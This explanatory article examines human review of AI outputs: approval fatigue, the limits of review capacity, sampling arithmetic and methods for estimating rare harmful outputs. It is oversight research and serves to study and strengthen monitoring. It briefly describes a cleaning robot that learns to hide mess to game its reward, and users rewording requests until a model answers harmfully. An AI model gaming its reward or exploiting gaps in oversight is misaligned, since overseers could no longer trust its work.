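# Human review of AI outputs: how far it scales, and correction after harm compared with prevention

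## What it means to review an AI system's outputs

Human review of AI outputs means that a person examines what an AI system produces and then accepts, changes, rejects or reports it. An output can be an answer in a chat window, a document, a change to a program's code, or an action the system takes with a tool, such as deleting a file or making a payment. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for people to oversee high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They also warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

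AI systems produce far more than people can read, and people miss errors in what they do read. How much this matters depends on the stage of a system's development or use at which the review happens, and on whether anyone can still stop the output at that point.

### Where people can look

People first review an AI system's outputs during training. Developers ask them to rate an output or choose the better of two, then adjust the system to produce more of what they preferred. No customer is relying on these outputs, so a bad one usually does no damage by itself. But the ratings, including mistaken ones, shape what the system produces later.

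Once the system is in use, a person can approve each output before it takes effect. For example, a coding agent (an AI system that works through a programming task in many steps) may ask its user before it runs a command. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate, because nothing comes out until they act. Someone who watches a running system is more like a switch, because the system carries on unless they halt it or change what it does. On one influential scale of automation, the computer at level five acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Although the two levels are adjacent, a supervisor who has left the room stops the system at level five and lets everything through at level six.

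People can also review outputs after they have taken effect. An auditor might read a sample of last week's logs, but can only change how the system behaves in future. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports three months of research in a setting of this kind. Others investigate complaints, in which case users or the people harmed determine what the investigator sees. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who orders a model to be retrained based on patients' reports. This works only if somebody notices the error, and a patient may never learn that software misread her scan.

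Most writing on the subject classifies these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human *in* the loop approves each decision, a human *on* the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Approval is the strongest control but the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Monitoring is quicker but depends on vigilance, which fades. Aggregate review works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining them according to the stakes, for instance by requiring individual approval only for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

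The phrase "human in the loop" has more than one meaning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three sources: aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the consequential act; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. The user of an AI agent may now do all three with one click on "approve". If the developer then trains on those clicks, careless approvals can influence the next version of the system.

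Approval is still the normal arrangement, according to almost everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). Many expected to move towards supervision as they gained confidence in their systems, but one who worked on defence surveillance could not do so because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. With agents, the move may come before anyone has enough confidence to justify it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says it is impossible for a person to approve every action of an agent on a long task. In practice, agents ask for approval of some actions, and after enough mostly harmless requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this *approval fatigue*.

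### Before harm or after it

A *preventive measure* lowers the chance or the size of harm before the harm occurs. A *reactive correction* changes a system after it has produced a harmful output in use. The same review can serve either purpose, depending on when it happens. Suppose an AI system drafts letters for patients leaving hospital, and one letter gives the wrong dose of a drug. A pharmacist who corrects the dose before the letter goes out prevents the harm. If the pharmacist finds the mistake in an audit a month later, after the patient has taken the pills, the hospital can only treat the patient and fix the system.

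Baum and Laux similarly separate live oversight from periodic oversight by whether the person can step in before a particular output takes effect. The length of the wait doesn't matter. If the hospital holds all its letters overnight and a pharmacist reads them in the morning, the review is still in time, but a check ten seconds after a bank has sent an irreversible payment is too late.

An output can also take effect some time before it does harm. If the letter with the wrong dose arrives on Monday and the patient starts the pills on Wednesday, an audit on Tuesday followed by a phone call still prevents the injury. Many outputs leave a gap like this, and its length determines whether a late review can help the person affected. There is little or no gap when an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

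Baum and Laux use "reactive" more broadly, for live supervision as well as audits, because in both the human responds to what the system is doing. They contrast it with setting limits in advance. In their example, a self-driving car asks for confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anybody to intervene. A person can still control the braking by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux suggest that for AI agents this kind of advance control may remain workable where speed and volume make the other kinds unworkable, but this is a structural argument that they do not test.

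Retraining a model after an audit also lowers the chance of later harm, and Gaube and colleagues describe it in those terms. But retraining is still a reactive correction if a harmful output in use prompted it. Its value then depends heavily on the *detection delay*, the time between the first harmful output of a given kind and the moment someone able to act learns of it, because the system can keep producing the same harm throughout that time.

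Other fields also distinguish preventing harm from correcting it afterwards, but they differ on which to favor. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US government audit office's rulebook for federal managers, emphasizes preventive controls. In *Content Moderation Online*, Chiao and Harel (2023) recast the dispute over speech on social media as a choice between preventing objectionable posts and punishing them afterwards, and they point out that prevention in this setting is a form of censorship. Blocking material in advance also has other drawbacks, such as stopping some that is harmless.

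### Two origins: the control room and the training run

Doubts about whether a person can do this job are much older than chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator gets the remaining tasks, which are mostly checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

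Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An operator who has spent months watching a plant run itself may no longer be skilled at running it, yet has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant, which takes time to form. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

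Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since they can copy figures without taking them in.

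Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions an impossible task, and her deepest objection concerns the operator's competence. The owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so no person can check its decisions one by one as it makes them. The operator can only ask whether they seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make these decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

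As remedies, she proposed alarms, regular practice at the controls or on a simulator, automatic systems that fail in obvious ways, and computers that make decisions by methods and at a speed the operator can follow. She gave the operator no role in failures that unfold within seconds. She argued that these require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

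Not all of this applies directly to AI. The half-hour limit comes from people watching displays where nothing changes, whereas someone reviewing chatbot answers has new text to read every couple of minutes, so experiments on inattention in that kind of work are a better guide. The argument about skill seems to apply better. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI agents erodes the skills overseers need, though theirs is a position paper and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging. AI outputs can also be harder to check than plant readings. A plant operator could often compare a reading with a target value, but a long report or a piece of code may have no single correct version to compare it with.

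The second origin is the training of AI systems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named *scalable oversight* as one of five research problems. Their example is a robot that cleans offices. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but that would take too long to do for every training example. They instead reward something easier to measure, such as the absence of visible dirt, and the robot may learn to hide the mess. One approach they discuss is to give the real reward on only a small share of training runs (they suggest trying a random 10 percent) and have the system learn which easily measured signals predict it.

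The same paper considers asking a human before the system tries anything risky, and finds the same obstacle. The system may need to try too many things for a person to check, or act too quickly for a person to judge. Researchers now use "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge well enough or fast enough unaided.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

How much a review achieves depends first on its *coverage*, the share of outputs that a person examines. The other basic quantities come from a two-by-two table. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, with these results:

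| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 80 | 495 |
| Reviewer lets it pass | 20 | 9,405 |

The *base rate* is the share of all examined outputs that are harmful, which in this table is 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent. The *catch rate*, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless outputs that the reviewer flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5 percent. This differs from the share of flags that are mistaken, which is 495 of 575, or 86 percent.

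The same definitions apply to a *monitor*, an automated check that scores outputs and passes some of them to people. For both reviewers and monitors, the two rates tend to move together. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. A reviewer who steps in on less evidence will catch more harmful outputs but also stop more harmless ones. How much evidence to require depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) make this point in *LAAF* about automated checks for made-up facts.

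A flag is also useful only if someone can act on it. Gaube and colleagues therefore ask whether the overseer has the authority and skill to intervene, and whether a workable intervention exists at that moment. There is little evidence on how often all these conditions are met. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability for AI language systems and found that few tested whether oversight intercepts harmful outputs. Most of the oversight research relied on simulated conditions.

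### An invented service

In a made-up example with round numbers, a service gives 10 million answers a day, and one in a million is seriously harmful, which makes 10 seriously harmful answers a day. Reviewing one answer takes 2 minutes. The company employs 100 reviewers, and each reads 200 answers a day, which takes 6 hours and 40 minutes without a break. Together they read 20,000 answers a day, a coverage of 0.2 percent.

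If the reviewers pick those answers at random, they can expect to see 20,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.02 harmful answers a day, or one every 50 days. The service gives 500 harmful answers in that time. The reviewers may also fail to recognise a harmful answer when they see it. At the 80 percent catch rate in the table, they would catch one about every 62 days on average.

The company could turn the audit into a gate by holding back 20,000 random answers a day until a reviewer has approved them. Of the 500 harmful answers in 50 days, the one in the sample would then do no damage if the reviewer caught it, but the other 499 would still go out.

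## How much output people can read

The invented service could have people read every answer only if it had enough reviewer time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time a reviewer needs to review one of them properly, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. The service gives 10 million answers a day and each takes 2 minutes to review, so V × L is 20 million minutes. Its 100 reviewers work 400 minutes each, so C is 40,000 minutes. Reading everything would take 20,000,000 ÷ 400 = 50,000 reviewers, or 500 times as many as the company employs.

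The service's coverage of 0.2 percent is C ÷ (V × L). The reviewers could raise it by reading faster, but reading all 10 million answers would leave them about a quarter of a second for each.

Better AI does not necessarily reduce the load. L includes the time to work out what kind of statement an output makes (a fact, an inference, an opinion), to judge it, and to act on the judgement, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection. Naito argues that more accurate models tend to reduce only the judging time. They can also increase V. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals still rise by half.

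### When load grows faster than capacity

Naito's main result concerns growth. Suppose the load V × L rises by a fixed percentage g each year, while capacity rises by a fixed amount because the institution hires the same number of reviewers every year. Let s be the starting capacity divided by the starting load, with s above 1, and let a be the yearly addition to capacity as a share of the starting capacity. Load catches up with capacity after t years, when

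(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

Load grows exponentially while capacity grows linearly, so load eventually exceeds capacity, however large s and a are.

If the institution hires nobody, t = ln s ÷ ln(1 + g). Doubling capacity adds ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, or 2.6 years at 30 percent annual growth. At the same growth rate, permanently removing 95 percent of the load adds 11.4 years. Slowing growth multiplies the remaining time, because the growth rate is in the denominator. The table applies the formula to an institution that starts with twice the capacity it needs.

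| Change made at the start | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| None (load grows 30 percent a year) | 2.6 |
| Double the capacity | 5.3 |
| Cut growth to 15 percent | 5.0 |
| Cut growth to 5 percent | 14.2 |
| Stop growth | Never |

So halving the growth rate helps this institution slightly less than doubling its capacity. Slowing growth gives an institution far more time only if growth falls close to zero or the institution starts with a lot of spare capacity. Slower growth would not be enough for the invented service, whose load is already 500 times its capacity.

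Naito calls the capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has measured how fast the load L grows, if it grows at all. Linear hiring is also an assumption. If capacity also grows by a percentage each year, load overtakes it only if load grows by a larger percentage.

For AI systems in general, the most important assumption is that every output needs review. Naito limits the argument to fields where errors can do severe damage, no mechanical check can settle whether an output is correct, a person or organisation answers for mistakes, and anyone may submit. Patent offices and courts fit this description. A patent office has to decide on each application, but a chatbot company has no duty to read every recipe its chatbot writes. If an automated check could pick out the one in a thousand of the service's answers most likely to be harmful, reviewing them would take 20,000 minutes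 a day, half of what its reviewers can handle. The check would miss some harmful answers, and if the number it sent to reviewers grew by 30 percent a year, the spare capacity would be gone in 2.6 years. Naito rightly objects that somebody has to verify the check as well, but testing it on some of its decisions takes much less time than reading every answer.

### What happened at one software company

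The best record of review under a growing load comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year.

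By April 2026, AI had written about 90 percent of the changes. The company's total volume was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but only 1.5 times as many developers acted as reviewers. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61, so L probably rose along with V.

The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. If those shares hold for all of the company's changes, about nine times as many went without human review at the end as at the start. The share with a substantive review, defined as one in which the reviewer wrote a comment, fell from 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. These silent approvals still covered about half of all changes, because the total number of changes had risen too. Some may reflect approval fatigue, but a reviewer can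 also read a change carefully and have no comments.

Meanwhile, automated AI review spread from about 19 to 84 percent of changes. Human review at the company did not get faster. Among merged changes with a substantive review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak, and about 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times fell because more changes skipped substantive review.

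Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than in the week after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were simply busier.

The lost review may have been catching little. Half of all changes were already getting silent approval before the surge, and the automated reviewers may have caught whatever the human reviewers would have. Alternatively, these measures may miss the damage. People undo a bad change only after someone notices that it is bad, and a security flaw can go unnoticed in a product for years. He and his colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that the company may have used AI for its safer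 changes.

The data are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't show which of the two readings is right. A company could learn more by planting known errors in some changes and recording who catches them, which Naito recommends as a way to detect declining review. The data also come from a single company with no cap on its spending on AI tools, so its reviewers probably faced a steeper rise in volume than most.

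### Code changes with no recorded review

Public code seems to show an even larger gap. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these changes, 61 percent had no recorded review. When there was a review, AI agents usually did all of it. People took part in reviewing only about 16 percent of all the changes.

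However, much of this seems to come from the projects rather than from the use of agents. In projects that received changes from both agents and people, 29 percent of the agents' changes had no recorded review, compared with 35 percent of the human ones. People took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the changes in each group. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2 percent on human changes.

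A missing record also does not prove that nobody reviewed the code. A developer may read an agent's code on her own screen before proposing it, without leaving a trace on GitHub. Not every proposed change ends up in the product, either.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at merged changes and found the opposite of the trend at the software company. The share of agent-written changes merged without human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written code. But for 40 percent of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5 percent for human-written ones. Agents' changes therefore get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less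 if she counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such records can show what is changing but not why. The records therefore can't show that overload is the cause.

### Four responses to overload

If an organisation has more output than its reviewers can handle, it can hire more reviewers, have them work faster, accept less material, or release some output unreviewed.

Hiring preserves the quality of review but costs the most, and it has to continue as long as the load grows. The invented service would need another 49,900 people. In specialised work, there may not be enough experts, or they may not stay. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe an industry panel on workplace AI where they heard of people generating a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and leaving an expert to spend hours correcting it. They say that burnout and turnover are high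 among such experts, and warn that less experienced replacements may trust AI more and sign off its work quickly. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that an overloaded organisation can lose review capacity while trying to add it.

Faster review lets people maintain coverage, but they examine each output less thoroughly. The best evidence of how this affects quality comes from patent offices. Naito cites a 2017 study by Frakes and Wasserman of patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. Promotion should not make an examiner less skilled, so the shorter time is the most likely explanation, although promotion may also change other things about how examiners work.

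A less damaging way to save time is to make each item easier to review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Most did not reject AI-written changes outright. They were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, came with a rationale and test results, and had a person who would answer questions and own the code afterwards. Requirements like these lower L by moving work back to whoever submitted the change. However, the survey recorded what reviewers said they would do and did not measure how much time they saved.

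Admitting less material lets reviewers check more of it, and more thoroughly, but restricts people who want to submit. The clearest case is arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10 percent a year over the first eight years and 40 percent a year over the last two. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026.

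Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improves its moderation. The Insider (2026) reports that rejected papers count towards the limit, because they also take up moderators' time, and that a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the rule by taking turns to upload. Naito points out that limiting the number of submissions doesn't limit their length, and that AI makes it easy to put more into each one.

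Some repositories also limit the kinds of papers they accept. In 2025 arXiv stopped accepting most computer-science review articles and position papers without proof of peer review, after it began to receive hundreds of review articles a month, 404 Media reported. Cohen (2026), who directs SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, says it turned away most papers about AI for about three months to reduce its moderators' workload.

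Rules like these take little effort to apply because nobody has to judge whether a paper is good, but for the same reason they delay good papers along with bad ones. They also can't remove the pressure from rising demand. Naito shows that if demand keeps compounding while review time stays fixed, either the queue grows without limit or the share of submissions accepted shrinks towards zero. A company that runs its own AI system has more control over volume than arXiv does, but the invented service would have to cut its output from 10 million answers a day to 20,000.

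Releasing output without review takes no immediate effort and delays nobody, but the organisation can then no longer use human review to prevent harm. This matters most where nobody can undo the effect. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Where managers don't decide, reviewers decide for themselves, one item at a time. Tate and Yang report that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes just "let it go".

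## What a sample of outputs can and cannot show

An organisation that releases most of its AI outputs unread can still estimate how often they are harmful by having people read a random sample. Whether this works depends mainly on how rare the harm is and whether later outputs resemble the sample.

### The size of the output space

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model has 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible answers of 100 tokens, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A few thousand answers are a tiny fraction of these, but that doesn't necessarily make them useless for checking the model.

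But a sample doesn't have to cover the possible answers. Nearly all of the 10^500 are gibberish that the model would practically never write, and a random sample of real outputs contains each kind of answer about as often as users receive it. If a share p of outputs has some flaw, the typical error of an estimate from n random outputs is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The formula for a random sample's margin of error includes the size of the sample but not the number of possible or actual outputs. If 10 percent of a service's answers contain a factual error, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give a figure between 8 and 12 percent, whether the service gives ten million answers a day or ten billion.

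Rare flaws are much harder to measure. For small p, the typical error as a fraction of p is about 1 ÷ √(np), where np is the expected number of flawed outputs in the sample. To estimate a rate to within about 10 percent of its value, reviewers need about 100 flawed outputs. That takes 1,000 reviews if one answer in ten is flawed, but 100 million if one in a million is, which is almost 14 years of work for the invented service's 100 reviewers. Even a rough estimate takes around a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026).

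### What a clean sample rules out

Reviewers who look for a rare harm will usually find nothing, and they need to know how much that proves. Suppose for now that they recognise every harmful output. The chance that one random output is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance that all n outputs in a sample are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that solves

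(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true error rate were above 3 ÷ n, a random sample of n outputs would have less than a 5 percent chance of containing no errors. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

The invented service's reviewers read 20,000 answers a day. If they find no seriously harmful answers in a day, they can conclude only that the harmful rate is probably below 1.5 in 10,000, which is 150 times the true rate of one in a million. At that limit, the service would give 1,500 seriously harmful answers a day instead of 10, and its reviewers would still find none on one day in twenty. To bring the limit down to one in a million, they would have to review 3 million answers without finding a harmful one, which would take 150 days.

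The reviewers would probably find at least one harmful answer. At the service's true rate, 3 million answers include three harmful ones on average, and the chance of none is 5 percent. If the sample contained one harmful answer, the 3 in the rule of three would rise to about 4.7, and the reviewers would need 237 days to establish the same limit. A company can expect to pass a test like this only if its true rate is well below the limit it wants to prove.

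Reviewers also miss some harmful outputs. If they catch a fraction c of them, the chance that a random output is harmful and they notice it is cp, and the rule becomes p ≈ 3 ÷ (cn). The table shows how many reviews without a catch the service would need and how much reviewer time they would take.

| Harmful rate to rule out | Catch rate 100 percent | Catch rate 80 percent | Catch rate 50 percent |
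|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 (1.5 days) | 37,500 (1.9 days) | 60,000 (3 days) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (15 days) | 375,000 (19 days) | 600,000 (30 days) |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million (150 days) | 3.75 million (188 days) | 6 million (300 days) |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million (4.1 years) | 37.5 million (5.1 years) | 60 million (8.2 years) |

A company has to know its catch rate to use these figures, which is another reason to plant known errors among the outputs. The catch rate can also differ by type of harm. If none of the reviewers knows that two drugs are dangerous together, they will pass every answer that recommends the combination, and a larger sample won't help.

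Automated graders can read far more than people, but the same arithmetic applies to them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent, the same limit that the rule of three gives for a clean sample of 100,000. Liu and colleagues cite more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour just below the threshold could occur about 75,000 times a day.

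### Changing use and deliberate searches

A sample of outputs reflects how people used the model while the sample was being collected. If collecting it takes reviewers 150 days, users may be asking for different things by the end, and the company may have changed the model.

Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between successive models, although OpenAI's adjustments to the live system may explain part of the variation. They also tried to predict a new model's behaviour by having it write the next reply in users' conversations with an older one. Their worst forecast was 21 times too low, but they traced most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live system. Without those differences, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5, because the mix of conversations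 had changed. Ordinary drift over a few months therefore looks manageable, but they warn against assuming the same when a model gains new tools or abilities.

Drift of this kind is accidental, but people who want a harmful answer can change their requests until they get one. A low rate of harmful answers in ordinary use is weak evidence of how long that takes. By the same calculation as the rule of three, someone who repeats a request that works with probability p has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in about 3 ÷ p tries.

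In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open models, without using tricks to get round their training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

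Rewording had an even larger effect on some requests. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender 1.4 times in 10 million. With the most effective of 25 plain rewordings, the estimate rose to 1.4 in 1,000, which cuts the number of tries needed from about 21 million to about 2,100. The lower estimate is uncertain because 10,000 direct samples could not confirm a rate that low, though they could confirm the higher one. A person who finds a wording that works can also share it, which can make a rare failure common.

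### Sampling where harm is more likely

Reviewers can find more harm with the same effort by reading more of the outputs where they expect harm. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the outputs into groups, sample each group separately, and weight each group's results by its size.

Suppose 1 percent of the invented service's answers are about medicines, and these 100,000 answers include 9 of the day's 10 harmful ones. If the reviewers spend half their time on this group, they read 10,000 answers with a harmful rate of 9 in 100,000, and can expect 0.9 harmful answers a day. A simple random sample of 20,000 gave them 0.02. To estimate the overall rate, they multiply each group's rate by its share of all answers:

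0.01 × 9/100,000 + 0.99 × 1/9,900,000 = 1/1,000,000

Stratified sampling weakens the check on the other 99 percent of the service's answers, which the remaining 10,000 reviews have to cover. If reviewers find no harmful answers in that sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the harmful rate for those answers, twice the limit from the simple random sample. Stratified sampling is therefore a good way to measure a danger the company already suspects, but it makes an unsuspected one harder to rule out.

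In *importance sampling*, the tester samples from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each failure to correct for the alteration. The weight is the output's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

For example, suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain question once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version gives the same answer once in 10. In 500 samples from the original model, the tester would usually see no harmful answers. In 500 samples from the altered version, the tester would see about 50. Each is weighted by the ratio of the original model's rate to the altered version's, which is 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate.

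Angell and colleagues made this work for real answers by adjusting a model's internal activity so that it refused less often. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor who can only send messages to a chatbot can't use it.

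It can also fail without warning if the altered model rarely produces something that the original does, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. In the example, suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are of a second kind, which the altered version gives only once in a million tries. A tester with 500 samples will almost never see that kind, so the estimate will usually be half the true value. In about one run in 2,000, the second kind will appear with a weight of 50, making the estimate about 1,000 times too high. The average over many runs is right, but a tester who does only one run can't tell that the estimate leaves out half the harmful answers.

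### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the first systematic test of such estimates for language models. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and asked how likely a random input was to make the model choose a particular token next. Each input was a string of random tokens of a given type, such as pieces of Python code or Spanish words. The models always chose their top-scoring token, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

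Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to get the true probabilities. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, direct sampling would almost always return zero, so it couldn't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. Both identified the input tokens that pushed the model towards the target and sampled them more often. One treated each input position separately, while the other changed the input one token at a time, so it could also detect combinations of tokens that mattered only together.

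The other two methods did not need to find an input that produced the target. The better one recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs just before it chose a token, and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would make the model choose the target. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, in which case some of the combinations could never occur. The last method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score, and did barely better than direct sampling.

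Importance sampling ranked first, but the ranking relied on the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to fit a correction to each method's estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using a formula that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the method that recombined internal activity overestimated probabilities, especially for those tokens.

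Parulekar and Liu also tested their own method, based on *splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For a one-in-a-million event, a tester can divide the path to it into six stages, each reached by one in ten samples from the stage before. At each stage, the tester discards the samples that fell short, then copies and varies the rest. Multiplying the six shares gives 0.1^6, or one in a million, from a few thousand samples. Their estimates were less biased than those of the older methods, but more scattered.

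The best method then depends on whether underestimating or overestimating is worse. Wu and Hilton's formula penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 points and one ten times too high by 1.4, so the method that overestimates scores better than splitting. A company deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might reasonably prefer that method too.

All of this work studied single tokens from tiny models, and as Wu and Hilton point out, a developer worried about one token could block it. Liu and colleagues apply a method related to splitting to whole answers from larger models. They pause the model at intervals, continue more copies of the partial answers that seem likely to become harmful, and reduce the weight of each copy to compensate. Poor guesses about which answers will become harmful make the estimate noisier but do not bias it.

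### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer may also want to know whether a failure that never appeared in a test of 1,000 requests will appear among the first 100,000 from real users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, try to predict this from how close the test requests came to producing the failure. A request that gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one on the thousandth try, so they estimate the probability that each test request produces the behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*.

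They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions these top scores fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that in a test of 1,000 requests the top 1 percent have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^-6, and the highest is 10^-4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in rarity. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 for the top request in 10,000 and 1.78 for the top request in 100,000. Among 100,000 requests, the developer should therefore expect one that produces the behaviour about 1.7 percent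 of the time, although no request in the test did so more than 0.01 percent of the time.

Low probabilities also add up. If 500,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the behaviour is 99 percent likely to occur at least once, even though no single request looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk.

Their main experiments covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all combinations, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

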